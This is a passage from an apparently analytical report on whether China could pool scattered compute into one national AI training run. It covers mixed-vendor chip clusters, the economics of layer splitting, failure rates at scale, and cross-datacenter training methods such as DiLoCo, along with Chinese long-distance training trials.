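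In October the Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued economic guidelines that include the computing network, according to Xinhua's *China's integrated computing network spurs new industrial opportunities* (2026). Later that month the Party's cyberspace commission told agencies to build it faster, Yicai (2026) reports. The latest document is a November 26 roadmap by three agencies for communications networks. Global Times' *China Unveils 2030 Roadmap for Next-generation Networks* (2026) reports that it includes a unified national platform to monitor and schedule compute, support for clusters of more than 10,000 chips, and links of 400 and 800 gigabits per second between computing hubs and areas of high demand. News accounts of these documents don't mention the 80 percent rule or a state budget of 2 trillion yuan for data centers.

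The two totals could still be consistent. Bloomberg's figure leaves out spending by private firms such as Alibaba and Tencent, so 2 trillion yuan from the state and about as much from companies would make the NDRC's 4 trillion. The funding sources are harder to reconcile. A program paid for mainly with government bonds doesn't seem to match one that relies mainly on enterprise investment, or the NDRC's statement in June that market forces would play the decisive role. Officials may have reduced the state's share after June, or they may count state telecom operators as enterprises, which they legally are.

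Who owns the new chips matters more for pooling than how many there are. If half of the $295 billion went to chips at $32,000 per H100e, it would buy 4.6 million H100e over five years. That is over 900,000 a year, slightly more than Huawei's estimated output for 2026. Because chip output is limited, the money would mostly shift a large part of the supply from private platforms to operators whose heads Beijing appoints. A later decision to give those chips to one project would then meet much less resistance.

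### What a single project would still need

Officials mostly talk about using the network's shared scheduling to give many users cheap and convenient compute. The industry ministry promotes "computing supermarkets" and "computing banks" for small and medium-sized firms. Schaefer sees the network as a response to American export controls. The state can do little more to speed up chip research, but it can use shared scheduling to get more work out of the hardware the country already has.

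The main exception is Liu's article in *Qiushi*, the Party's leading theoretical journal, published in the same month as the central guidelines. Liu wants better networks to join the country's resources into "one immense supercomputer". An article in *Qiushi* carries some political weight, but the roadmap published six weeks later includes faster links and no mention of a single giant computer.

To use the network for one project, the state would need a way to order owners to contribute computing power. Owners currently decide what to offer. The industry ministry's action plan for computing interconnection covers only "public" computing resources and describes the effort as led by the market and promoted by the government. An engineer at a ministry think tank told a conference in 2025 that "everything will be handed over to our cloud", but his slides gave 2028 as the target for connecting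 public resources. A national project would also need the right to interrupt other customers' computing for months, and someone would have to decide who would compensate them. With the new monitoring system, officials could at least see where the large clusters are and how busy they are, and decide which owners to approach first.

The project would also need common software. The same engineer said users wouldn't have to care which chips their programs ran on, and that may become true for small jobs. A dispatcher can send a program written for Nvidia chips to a center that has them, but it can't make the program run well on Huawei's chips. Moving a frontier training program from one to the other takes skilled engineers a long time.

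Link speed would matter most if the project wanted to spread a single training run across several sites. The 200-gigabyte list of gradients from the earlier example would take 27 minutes to send over the 1-gigabit line that western centers found expensive, and 4 seconds over one of the planned 400-gigabit links. Even 4 seconds is slow, because the standard training method requires this exchange at every step, and the project would have to reserve those links or share them with other users. A split workload could run on much less bandwidth.

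Large sites would be the most useful addition, and they don't depend on the dispatcher. The September plan calls for clusters of 10,000 and 100,000 chips. Lianhe Zaobao, citing the state broadcaster CCTV, reports that the first 100,000-chip cluster made entirely with Chinese technology went into operation in Zhengzhou in August. The chips' speed is unclear, but one cluster that size would be more useful for pretraining than a thousand small centers with the same total number of chips. If Beijing decided on one project, it could reserve the Zhengzhou cluster and direct new chips to one or two similar sites long before the rest of the network worked as Gao hopes.

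## Training one model on Nvidia and Chinese chips together

A project that took over existing data centers would get Nvidia chips from some owners, several generations of Huawei Ascends from others, and smaller numbers of chips from other Chinese makers. To use them all in a single pretraining run, its engineers would have to build a mixed cluster, which combines accelerators of different makes or generations. *AI 2027* calls this mostly a matter of effort and testing. Published experiments suggest this is about right for a couple of thousand chips. A frontier run could need forty times as many, and none of the large experiments is known to have combined Nvidia chips with Chinese ones.

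### What breaks when makes are mixed

The first problem is software. Developers usually write training programs in PyTorch, an open-source toolkit that passes each operation to code supplied by the chipmaker. Nvidia's code is based on CUDA, while Huawei and the other chipmakers have their own. An operation may be missing on one make of chip, slow on another and slightly different on a third. *H2* (Tang, Li et al., 2025) describes a system from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory that puts a common layer over the code of four makes. It covers more than 300 operations, and developers can use it by adding one line to an existing program.

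Someone still has to write a fast version of every operation for every type of chip. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a technical report by the Ling Team at the Chinese payments company Ant Group, warns that this is a particular problem for models with "experts". Some platforms lack the operations that send tokens to the right expert, or carry them out inconsistently.

The next problem is communication between chips. Chips exchange data through a library that the chipmaker also supplies. Nvidia's works only on Nvidia chips and is designed for identical ones, according to *Simulating LLM training workloads for heterogeneous compute and network infrastructure* (Kumar, Temura and colleagues, 2025). An Ascend therefore can't simply join a group of H100s that are averaging their gradients. The crude method is to copy the data from the chip to its server's main memory, send it over the network, and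 copy it into the other chip. Tang and colleagues wrote a library that lets a network card read directly from the memory of one make of chip and write directly to another's. This cut the average delay to about a tenth. Whole training runs gained less, because much of the communication happens while the chips are calculating. In a test with 1,408 chips, going back to the crude method made each training step 10 percent longer.

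Chips of different makes also differ in speed and memory, and a faster chip doesn't always have more memory. *MemX* (Meng, Sun and Zhu, 2026) points out that Nvidia's older chips kept a fairly constant ratio between the two, which made it easy to combine generations. The H20, which is slow but has plenty of memory, broke this pattern. Among Chinese chips, Biren's BR104P is faster on paper than Huawei's Ascend 910B but has half the memory.

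The last problem is that different chips give slightly different answers to the same sum. Computers round their results, so the order of addition can change the total. If a chip kept only three digits, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 would come to 100 when added from left to right, because each 0.4 would disappear in rounding. Adding the two small numbers first would give 100.8, which rounds to 101. Each chipmaker chooses its own order for the billions of additions in a large multiplication.

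Tang and colleagues measured the effect by training a 20-billion-parameter model for 300 steps on each of their four makes of chip and on an Nvidia A100. They compared the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts its training text. The average difference from the A100 was between 0.4 and 1.2 percent, within their limit of 1.5 percent. But 300 steps is a very short run, and the Ling Team, which trained for far longer, found that minor errors could accumulate into significant differences between hardware platforms. Such differences don't necessarily make a model worse, but they make it harder to tell whether a sudden jump in the loss comes from bad data, a programming error or one make of chip.

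### Giving the faster chips more layers

Engineers can avoid some of these problems by choosing carefully how to divide the work between different makes of chip. For a 70-billion-parameter model on 2,048 chips, Kumar and colleagues report that splitting the arithmetic inside each layer requires about 350 exchanges per training step. Splitting the data requires two exchanges of 4.4 gigabytes, and splitting the model by layers requires eight exchanges of only about 67 kilobytes each. The boundary between two layers is therefore the easiest place to join two makes.

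In the H2 system, each stage of the model runs on chips of a single make. For example, chips of make A might hold the first 40 layers and chips of make B the rest. Training can use many copies of the model, but every copy of the first 40 layers is on make A, so those chips average the gradients for these layers only with chips of the same make. Only the intermediate results pass between the two makes.

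The stages work like an assembly line, whose speed depends on the slowest station. Suppose a model has 70 layers and the project has equal numbers of two kinds of chip, one with a speed of 1.0 and the other with a speed of 0.4. If the fast chips take L₁ layers and the slow ones L₂, then

time per piece of the batch = the larger of L₁ / 1.0 and L₂ / 0.4

The best split makes the two times equal. This happens at 50 and 20 layers, since 50 / 1.0 and 20 / 0.4 are both 50.

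| Layers on fast chips | Layers on slow chips | Time on fast chips | Time on slow chips | Throughput compared with the best split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 50 | 50 | 100% |
| 35 | 35 | 35 | 87.5 | 57% |
| 40 | 30 | 40 | 75 | 67% |
| 70 | 0 | 70 | 0 | 71% |

Splitting the work evenly gives only 57 percent of the best throughput, while switching off the slow chips gives 71 percent. Adding weak chips to a cluster can therefore slow it down. These figures exclude communication and the time it takes to fill the assembly line.

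The best split may not fit if the fast chips have small memories, because their 50 layers take up two and a half times as much memory as the slow chips' 20. If the fast chips had room for only 40 layers, the slow chips would have to take 30, and throughput would fall to 67 percent.

Meng and colleagues ran into this problem with two real makes of chip, which they call X and Y and whose specifications match those they give for the BR104P and the Ascend 910B. They trained a small model with 32 layers and calculated from measured speeds that X should take 21 of them. But X had enough memory for only 8, which left Y with 24. At that split the pair delivered 55 trillion operations per second, less than either make achieved running only its own layers (70 for X and 86 for Y) and only 35 percent of the two combined. The figures aren't fully consistent, since X was supposed to be nearly twice as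 fast as Y in practice but was slower when each ran alone. However, the loss from unequal waiting matches the prediction from the layer arithmetic.

Engineers can save memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them when the corrections come back through the model. This requires extra arithmetic, so it makes sense only on the chips that are short of memory. Engineers can also put the chips with the most memory at the start of the line, where more intermediate results pile up. A 32-layer model on just 16 chips can be arranged in about 100 million ways, so the H2 and MemX teams both wrote programs that can now find a good arrangement in seconds.

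### What the experiments found

The H2 team trained a 100-billion-parameter model on combinations of four unnamed makes, using between 768 and 2,432 chips. The combinations often ran faster than the sum of their parts, which the team calls a "superlinear" speedup. It compared the throughput of each mixed cluster with this sum:

speedup ratio = tokens per second in the mixed cluster / (n₁t₁ + n₂t₂ + …)

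Here n is the number of chips of each make, and t is the tokens per second that one such chip processed when 256 of them trained the model without other makes. The ratio was 109 percent with 256 chips from each of three makes, and 104 percent with another 256 from the fourth. The highest ratio for any combination was about 116 percent.

A mixed cluster can train a model faster than the combined speed of its chips in separate clusters, because different makes of chip compensate for each other's weaknesses. Fast chips with little memory, training a large model on their own, have to spend time recalculating results they couldn't store. In a mixed cluster, they can handle the model's later layers, which need less memory, while slower chips with more memory handle the earlier ones.

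This also means the baseline was low. On paper, the fourth make of chip was at least one and a half times as fast as an A100. Alone, it processed only 99.5 tokens per second, which at six FLOP per parameter per token is at most 13 percent of its peak speed. It had so little memory that it had to keep part of its data in the server's main memory. Because the baseline is a sum that includes this poor result, it is easier to beat than a well-run uniform cluster of the same size.

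The four-make cluster reached 104 percent partly because it used batches of 8 million tokens, while each make had trained alone with batches of 2 million. When the mixed cluster also used 2 million, the ratio fell to 77 percent. Larger batches divide into more pieces, so the chips spend a smaller share of their time waiting for the assembly line to fill. Large runs normally use large batches, so the higher figure is probably more relevant, but a larger uniform cluster could use large batches too.

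The cluster that combined four makes of chip was small. Its 1,024 chips processed about 114,000 tokens per second, which is what roughly 170 H100s would manage running 16-bit arithmetic at 40 percent utilization. At that rate, training the model on 10 trillion tokens would have taken almost three years.

Meng and colleagues ran the only one of these experiments known to combine Nvidia chips with other vendors' chips at the same time. Their cluster had 20 chips: four A100s and eight from each of two unnamed vendors. (They also describe a second cluster as cross-vendor, but its six chips are all Nvidia's.) They collected measurements from 1,628 arrangements. Their program predicted the speed of each with an average error of 12 percent and correctly identified the fastest. Results for 40 and 60 chips come from a simulation that extends the same measurements. The experiment shows that planning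 a mixed cluster is manageable, but it didn't measure how much of the chips' combined speed a large mixed cluster would deliver.

A different method may work better when the chips come from one maker. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ETH*, divide the data unequally instead of the layers. In the example with speeds of 1.0 and 0.4, the fast chips and the slow chips would each hold a full copy of the model, and the fast chips would process 50 of every 70 pieces of text while the slow chips processed 20. A faster chip doesn't need a larger memory, because it works through its extra pieces one after another. The work can also be divided much more finely, because a batch contains far more pieces of text than a model has layers. When each stage has only five layers, moving one layer changes a stage's work by 20 percent.

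The team tested clusters that paired two versions of the Ascend 910B, using up to 1,024 chips and models of up to 175 billion parameters. Under the older methods, which divide only the layers, the slowest chips took almost twice as long as the fastest when training the largest model. ETH trained up to twice as fast as those methods. That speedup is relative to other programs for mixed clusters, so unlike the H2 ratio, it doesn't show how much a project would lose by mixing chips. The team also got similar gains when it combined A100s with Nvidia's RTX 3090, a gaming card, but it never put Nvidia and Huawei chips in the same cluster.

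Extending ETH to several vendors would be difficult because the two copies of the model, each on a different kind of chip, have to average their gradients. H2 avoids this exchange between different vendors' chips because it is so hard to write a fast version that works on all of them. For a national project, ETH would be most useful at sites with several generations of Ascend, such as Huawei's Horinger campus.

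### Moving a run from one make to another

A project could also use different makes of chip one after another. The Ling Team did this with Ling-Plus, a model with 290 billion parameters that uses about 29 billion of them for each token. The team trained it on 9 trillion tokens across five hardware configurations. Its report lists the chips' speed and memory but not their names. Three of the five look like Nvidia's A100, H20 and either the H100 or the H800. The most readily available one closely resembles Huawei's Ascend 910B2.

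To move a training run to another cluster, engineers have to copy the model's parameters, the training data and the optimizer's records of how each parameter has been changing. The data and records can reach petabytes. Engineers then have to check that the run continues on the new cluster as it would have on the old one. The team built tools to compare its clusters, but it lists moving runs between accelerators among its continuing difficulties.

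Ling-Plus performed well for early 2025. Before fine-tuning, it scored above DeepSeek's V2 on most of the tests the team reports, though the team acknowledges it was weaker than V3. Its pretraining took about 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a quarter of the compute in the earlier 100-billion-parameter example.

The team estimates that training on 1 trillion tokens would cost 6.35 million yuan on the fastest chips and 5.08 million, or 20 percent less, on cheaper hardware. If the cheaper hardware was the chip resembling the 910B2, utilization works out to about 18 percent at the report's hourly prices, compared with 21 percent on the fastest chips. The cheaper chips would then have lost little efficiency, though both figures are low.

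Moving a training run between clusters lets a project use whichever one is free, which could shorten its wait. But the run can't use more chips than its current cluster has, so this is closer to shared scheduling than to combining the country's chips in one run.

### From a thousand chips to a hundred thousand

The experiments are much smaller and shorter than a frontier run. With batches of 16 million tokens, training on 10 trillion tokens takes 625,000 steps.

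| Experiment | Makes used at the same time | Largest real cluster | Longest training reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | Up to four, all unnamed | 2,432 chips | Speed tests only for the mixed clusters |
| Meng and colleagues | Nvidia and two unnamed vendors | 20 chips | Speed tests only |
| Yu and colleagues | One vendor, two chip models | 1,024 chips | 2,000 steps |
| Ling Team | Moved between five configurations | Not published | 9 trillion tokens |

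Failures hardly matter in a speed test with 1,000 chips, but they can dominate a run with 100,000. Suppose each chip, together with its share of the servers and cables, stops the run once in five years, or about 43,800 hours. Then

time between stops = 43,800 hours / number of chips

A run on 1,000 chips would stop about every 44 hours, and one on 100,000 chips every 26 minutes. If restarting takes 10 minutes and the system saves its progress every five minutes, each stop wastes about 12.5 minutes, including repeated work. The smaller run would still spend over 99 percent of its time on useful training, but the larger one only about two-thirds. These numbers are illustrative. Engineers can do much better by keeping spare servers ready and restarting only the part that failed, but that is difficult. The industry ministry's research goal of keeping 10,000 chips training stably for 30 days would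 mean recovering from more than 160 stops at the same failure rate per chip.

Recovering from a server failure is harder in a mixed cluster. The project would need spare servers of every make, because an Ascend server can't simply take over the layers of a failed Nvidia one. If it ran out of spares, it would have to divide the layers differently and load them again. The search programs can find a new division in seconds, but moving the parameters takes longer. A software update from any maker could also introduce a fault that appears only in combination with the other makers' software.

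Some faults only slow a chip down, but in the standard training method all the other chips then have to wait for it. The Ling Team used a method that lets groups of chips take several steps on their own before combining their results. The groups can combine results at fixed times instead of after a fixed number of steps, so faster groups complete more steps in between. In the team's tests, this made training up to 66 percent faster when some chips were slow. It could also help a cluster that mixes Nvidia and Chinese chips, though training can become less effective if the groups' copies of the model diverge for too long.

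A mixed run on 100,000 chips may still be possible. The software problems are fairly well understood, and a state project could assign hundreds of engineers to them. But good efficiency on 1,000 chips for a few hours is weak evidence for good efficiency on 100,000 chips for three months, especially since nobody has published a complete frontier-scale run that combined chips from several makers.

### Using only Chinese chips

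The alternative is a uniform cluster of domestic chips, such as Ascends. Engineers have to adapt their code to Ascends for either kind of cluster, but a mixed one also requires them to join the Ascends to Nvidia chips.

Whether the extra work pays off depends on how much compute the second make adds. Mixing makes a single run faster only if

efficiency of the mix > compute of the larger group / compute of both groups

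With equal numbers of chips at speeds of 1.0 and 0.4, the mix has to be more than 71 percent efficient to beat the fast chips alone. At 77 percent, the lowest ratio in the H2 paper, it would be only 8 percent faster. At 109 percent, it would be 53 percent faster. If the two groups had equal compute, mixing them would help at any efficiency above 50 percent. Huawei chips and high-end Nvidia chips each make up a large part of China's national stock, so combining them could bring a large gain. But most of the Huawei chips are in different buildings from the Nvidia chips, and a project could split its workload between the two groups instead of training one model on both.

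Chinese chips have a better training record than they did two years ago. Huawei reported in 2025 that it had trained Pangu Ultra, a 135-billion-parameter model, on 13.2 trillion tokens using 8,192 Ascend chips. That comes to about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, seven times as much as Ling-Plus. The trillion-parameter run that Meituan claims would be a much bigger step, but outsiders haven't confirmed it.

*AsyncHZP* (Bai, Huang et al., 2025) gives more detailed figures from ByteDance. The tests used a cluster made up entirely of one unnamed "alternative AI accelerator", which has 64 gigabytes of memory and about the same speed as the Ascend 910B3. A 36-billion-parameter model reached 46 percent utilization on 256 chips and 42 percent on 1,024, roughly what a developer would hope for from Nvidia chips. A 100-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, the design that most leading Chinese developers now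 use, reached only 27 percent on 384 chips.

The decline in efficiency as chips are added is a concern for larger clusters, although the ByteDance team attributes it mainly to texts of unequal length. If every fourfold increase in chips took away another 9 percent of the efficiency, utilization for the smaller model would be about 31 percent on 100,000 chips, before any losses from failures, but this is a crude extrapolation from three measurements. The tests measured only speed, so they don't show that ByteDance trained any of its released models on these chips.

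Many more models run on Chinese chips than have been fully trained on them. Running a model is easier than training one because a small group of chips can hold a copy and process requests without calculating gradients or synchronizing with thousands of other chips. If a chip fails, some users have to resend their requests. A developer can therefore announce on release day that its model runs on Ascend chips even if it did all the training on Nvidia hardware.

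In August 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepSeek had been unable to complete a training run on Huawei's Ascend chips, even with Huawei engineers on site, and had gone back to Nvidia chips for training while using Ascends to run the model. It has reportedly been trying again to train on Ascends with V5. If V5 turns out well, it will be better evidence that a Chinese project can train a leading model without Nvidia than any of the mixed-cluster experiments.

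For now, a national project would probably do best to pretrain on the largest uniform cluster it could assemble. If it had to mix chips, different generations of Huawei's Ascend would be the easiest to combine, since they share software and a communication library. Adding Nvidia chips to the same run would make sense mainly if they were already at the same site and numerous enough to justify months of extra engineering.

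## Training one model across distant data centers

A training run that needed much more compute than Huawei's Horinger campus can provide would have to wait for a bigger site or combine several existing ones. According to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, a large pretraining run doesn't need one large site, contrary to conventional wisdom, at least if the owner can connect the sites with fast enough links.

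### Delay and bandwidth

Distance between data centers delays signals and limits bandwidth, the amount of data a link can carry each second. Light travels through glass fiber at about 200,000 kilometers per second, so a signal takes 10 milliseconds to cover 2,000 kilometers and 20 milliseconds to go there and back. Engineers can do little to reduce this delay, but they can increase bandwidth by adding fibers or sending more colors of light through each one.

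At two bytes each, the gradients for a model with 1 trillion parameters take up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. A link of 1 terabit per second needs 16 seconds to send them. A distance of 2,000 kilometers adds a delay of only 10 milliseconds, so the exchange would take about as long as it would over 2 kilometers.

Suppose each training step takes 10 seconds of computing, which is roughly how long 12,000 H100s would need to process a batch of 16 million tokens at 8-bit precision and 40 percent utilization. The table gives the total training time relative to computing time alone if all the chips are idle during each exchange.

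| Link speed | Time for one exchange | Exchange at every step | Exchange every 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 1,600 times as long | 4.2 times as long |
| 100 gigabits per second | 160 seconds | 17 times as long | 3% longer |
| 400 gigabits per second | 40 seconds | 5 times as long | 0.8% longer |
| 1 terabit per second | 16 seconds | 2.6 times as long | 0.3% longer |
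| 100 terabits per second | 0.16 seconds | 2% longer | No noticeable difference |

Over a link of 1 terabit per second between data centers, exchanging gradients at every step would leave the chips idle more than 60 percent of the time. Exchanging them once every 500 steps would add 16 seconds for every 83 minutes of computing.

Adding chips makes the problem worse. With 120,000 H100s, the same step would take 1 second of computing, but the exchange would still take 16 seconds. Engineers could give the larger cluster a larger batch, but beyond a threshold called the critical batch size, extra text in each step improves the model very little.

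Delay matters more when chips exchange data many times per step. In the example from Kumar and colleagues, splitting the arithmetic inside each layer requires about 350 exchanges per step. If each exchange crossed 2,000 kilometers, delay would add 3.5 seconds to each step, whatever the bandwidth. Over long distances, engineers therefore send only gradients or the intermediate results that pass between layers.

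Long links also lose more data than the cables inside a data center, according to *GeoPipe* (2025), which describes a training system for sites joined by 120 kilometers of fiber. The sender detects a lost packet only after a round trip. On a 2,000-kilometer link running at 1 terabit per second, the sender would transmit another 2.5 gigabytes in that time.

### Linking campuses in the United States

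With enough bandwidth, distant sites can exchange gradients at every step. NVIDIA trained a 340-billion-parameter model on 3,072 of its chips in one data center, then repeated the run with half the chips in Chicago and half in Virginia, about 1,000 kilometers apart. Utilization fell only from 51 to 49 percent.

The method reduces how much data travels between the cities. The chips at each site add up their gradients, so that each chip holds the site's total for one part of the model. Each chip then exchanges its total with its counterpart at the other site and shares the result with the other chips at its own site. The software also sends the data in pieces while the chips continue computing. NVIDIA sells the hardware and doesn't give the bandwidth of the link, but this is still the strongest published evidence that a large model can train over such a distance.

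Epoch AI analyzed a much larger hypothetical case, in which 23 American sites on a 4,800-kilometer ring of fiber would train a 72-trillion-parameter model. Each training step would take about 5 seconds. Links of 6 petabits per second (6,000 terabits) would complete each exchange between sites in about 0.22 seconds, adding at most 5 days to a 100-day run. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centers.

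*GeoPipe*, by contrast, calls dedicated high-bandwidth networks impractical because they cost too much and sit idle too often. Both views can be right, since the cost of digging a trench depends on its length, not on how many chips it connects. Epoch AI puts the American price at $53,000 per kilometer, so laying 2,000 kilometers of fiber underground would cost about $106 million. That is 4 percent of the price of the 160,000 Huawei chips that DeepSeek reportedly ordered. For a center with 1,000 such chips, the fiber would cost more than six times as much as the chips. China's costs could be lower because it has already laid cables between its hubs, but connecting a few large sites would still be far cheaper than connecting many small ones.

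Corning, which makes optical fiber, found in a simulation that the delay over distances of tens to hundreds of kilometers could significantly reduce chip utilization (*Modeling the Impact of Fiber Latency on Compute-Communication Overlap* (2026)). The loss depends on how much computing the chips can do while data travels. NVIDIA's test used a very large model and a modest number of chips, which made the delay easy to hide.

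American developers already train across several data centers. OpenAI did so for GPT-4.5 and Google for Gemini 1.5, according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), though the distances aren't public. Many of the sites are probably close together. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes a network that joins neighboring buildings. Each complete copy of the model stays inside one building or network zone, and only gradient averaging uses the links between them.

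Microsoft wants to train across distant regions too. Dylan Patel, founder of the research company SemiAnalysis, said Microsoft had signed fiber deals worth more than $10 billion to connect its data centers, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. But Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single campuses as long as they can get enough power for them, because each extra site requires more permits, adds possible failures and complicates the software.

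Chinese planners would link sites because the country's existing chips are scattered, whereas American companies do it mainly because one location may not have enough electricity. The state could avoid this problem by directing chips to a single site, but only for new chips.

### Training with fewer exchanges

The alternative to faster links is to exchange data less often. Researchers at Google DeepMind, Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, introduced the best-known method, whose name is short for Distributed Low-Communication. It works in rounds:

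1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own share of the text for many steps, perhaps 500, without contacting the others.
3. Each site calculates its move, meaning the difference between its parameters now and at the start of the round.
4. The sites average their moves and use the result to update the shared model.
5. Every site copies the updated model, and the next round begins.

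In simplified form, step 4 is

update = average move + m × previous update

new shared parameters = old shared parameters + r × update

Here m determines how much of the previous update carries over, and r is the size of the step. With m = 0 and r = 1, the sites would average their models. Douillard and colleagues found that carrying over part of the previous update works much better. On a standard collection of web text, the method with eight groups of chips performed as well as ordinary training, with 500 times less communication.

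The method's weakness is that the copies drift apart during each round. If two copies move equally far but at right angles, the average of their moves is 71 percent as long as either one. With eight copies, all at right angles to each other, it is 35 percent as long. In practice, the moves point partly in the same direction because all the copies are learning the same language, but more sites or longer rounds tend to cancel out more of the work.

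Making up for a small drop in quality can take considerably more compute. If a model's loss falls as the 0.05 power of compute, as in OpenAI's early scaling studies, a model whose loss is 1 percent too high would need about 22 percent more compute to catch up.

The published results are encouraging, though the models are small. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) reports that DiLoCo beat ordinary training on models with 4 and 10 billion parameters while reducing communication more than 100-fold. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) compares the two methods using eight groups of chips and models of up to 9 billion parameters. In its largest test by compute, which trained a 5-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens, DiLoCo averaged 69.8 percent on text tests and ordinary training averaged 70.1 percent. This gap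 is within the noise, but such tests are too coarse to rule out a loss of several percent in compute.

The Google team's improved version divides the model into 24 fragments and exchanges one per step, so data crosses the link steadily instead of in bursts. The sites keep training while the data travels. A central program collects fragments from whichever sites are ready, waits briefly for slower ones, and gives more weight to fragments from sites that have processed more text.

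In a test that mixed two generations of Google's own chips, waiting for all eight groups kept the chips busy only 84 percent of the time. Without any wait, the chips stayed fully busy, but the score on image tests fell from 37.6 to 25.7 percent. With the brief wait, the chips also stayed fully busy, and the score was 37.0 percent.

The separation also limits the damage from failures, because a broken chip stops only its own group. In a simulation with 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year, eight separate groups did 88 percent of the work they could have done without failures. A single cluster did 58 percent, even though it could continue with fewer chips after a failure.

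*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google used the method to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, over links of only 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Training was more than 20 times faster than it would have been with ordinary synchronization over those links. A volunteer project, Consilience, set out to train a 40-billion-parameter model over the internet.

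The bandwidth for a larger model is easy to estimate. If the data flows continuously,

bits per second = 16 × number of parameters / (steps per round × seconds per step)

With 10-second steps, a trillion-parameter model would need about 67 gigabits per second of bandwidth for rounds of 24 steps, and about 3 for rounds of 500. A cluster ten times as fast would need ten times the bandwidth. The 400-gigabit links that China plans between its computing hubs would be enough for most of these cases.

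It is much less certain that learning would remain efficient. The Google team's 5-billion-parameter run took about 3 × 10²² FLOP, less than 1/300 of the compute Huawei reported for Pangu Ultra. The team found that DiLoCo compares better with ordinary training as models grow, which is a good sign for frontier runs. But nobody has published a frontier-scale run of this kind, and a project that relied on it would risk wasting months of work on a large share of the nation's chips.

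Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* concludes that decentralized training is technically feasible at frontier scale, but forecasts that developers who rely on it will not gather a frontier amount of compute this decade. That forecast applies to groups that have to recruit their chips over the internet, and a Chinese state project might be able to direct far more compute.

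Even so, every site in a DiLoCo run needs enough memory to train a complete copy of the model. Training commonly takes about 16 bytes per parameter, including the optimizer state, so a trillion-parameter model needs about 16 terabytes. That would fill 250 chips with 64 gigabytes each, before counting intermediate results. A center with 200 old chips couldn't take part. One with 1,000 could, but it would process only a small fraction as much text per round as a site with 12,000 similar chips.

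### What the Chinese trials tested

Liu Yunjie's claim of 98 percent efficiency over 2,000 kilometers dates to December 2025 or earlier. That month, the Future Network Test Facility opened in Nanjing under his direction. The facility has more than 55,000 kilometers of optical lines across 40 cities. Tom's Hardware's *China switches on CENI research network with 72TB transfer test across 1000km* describes it as an experimental research network, so it can connect computing centers but does not add AI chips.

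The facility's main strength is its ability to reserve a channel with guaranteed bandwidth. At the opening, engineers sent data through a reserved channel and an ordinary one, then added interfering traffic. The reserved channel stayed at about 50 gigabits per second, while the ordinary one dropped from 42 to less than 1, Science and Technology Daily reported. Guaranteed bandwidth would be useful for training because one slow link can hold up every chip in the run.

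A more widely reported demonstration moved 72 terabytes of telescope data in 1.6 hours, compared with 699 days over the traditional internet. The 699-day figure implies a connection of about 10 megabits per second, which is slower than many home connections. The comparison is therefore of little use for judging the improvement over the networks a computing center would otherwise use.

Liu also told the newspaper that a model with hundreds of billions of parameters would need more than 500,000 training steps, each taking about 16 seconds on the facility's network. Turning off the reserved channel and adding interfering traffic would lengthen each step by more than 20 seconds, adding almost four months to a run of about three months. The slower case is a deliberately congested network, not a single data center. The 98 percent figure compares the network with a single data center, but the newspaper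 does not report which model was used or how many chips.

The training test probably didn't exchange full gradients over a channel like the one in the demonstration. For a 100-billion-parameter model, that would take 32 seconds at 50 gigabits per second, twice as long as the whole training step. *AI大模型跨域训练池化调度技术体系白皮书* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from Liu's institute, Purple Mountain Laboratories, describes a different approach, which puts some of the model's layers at each site, sends only intermediate results between sites, and averages gradients within each center.

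Their software sends one piece of the batch while the chips compute the next. It also copies outgoing data to ordinary memory so that general-purpose processors can handle the transfer while the AI chips keep working. They estimate that tens of gigabits per second are enough for this traffic. But no site has a complete model, so a failure at one site soon stops the others.

In the white paper, Zhou and colleagues, who made China's best-known long-distance training claim, focus mainly on companies that want to adapt an existing model to their own data, which might take a few dozen chips for three days. They expect frontier developers to choose at most three sites, preferably in the same city and with the same hardware, or to move the servers into one room if they can. A state project might have less choice about spreading its training runs across the country.

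*Real-World Validation of Long-Haul Cross-Datacenter Network for Large Language Model Training* (Lei, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a paper from China Telecom and Huawei, reports a test that used 1,024 GPUs in two data centers 120 kilometers apart and lost 3 percent of performance. The researchers controlled how much data each server sent and gave the most important packets priority. MEA Tech Watch's *China Telecom Deploys 800G/λ and C+L Technologies to Power Distributed Training* probably describes the same trial. It reports that the model was a 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 and that training was more than 95 percent as efficient as centralized training.

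China Telecom later announced a pilot with a 177-billion-parameter model and 1,024 GPUs over 500 kilometers of fiber in the field, according to Developing Telecoms' *China Telecom Completes Pilot Commercial Deployment of LLM Distributed Training*. In April 2025, China Electronics News reported China Mobile's figure of 70 gigabits per second over 5,000 kilometers, which is a data transfer speed, not a training result. At that speed, the 2-terabyte list of gradients would take almost four minutes to send.

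Zhou and colleagues mention that Shanghai AI Laboratory, China Telecom and China Unicom announced training across 1,500 kilometers on different types of chips. As announced, this was the most ambitious test. Zhou and colleagues complain that Chinese groups publicize such tests but disclose few details. A limited search found no first-hand account of the model, the number of chips or the efficiency.

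High efficiency with 1,024 chips may not last as the sites grow. If the chips in the GPT-3 test were about as fast as Nvidia's A100 and each batch had 4 million tokens, a step would take about 33 seconds. A link of 85 gigabits per second could send all the gradients in that time. With 100,000 such chips and the same batch size, a step would take a third of a second, so the link would have to be about 100 times as fast. Larger batches would reduce the required speed, but the operators would still need much faster links than they needed for their tests.

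According to Zhou and colleagues, none of the earlier Chinese tests joined data centers with different owners. A national project would have to do so once it used sites from more than one company or operator, and each owner would have its own network, security rules and management software.

### Work that other sites can do

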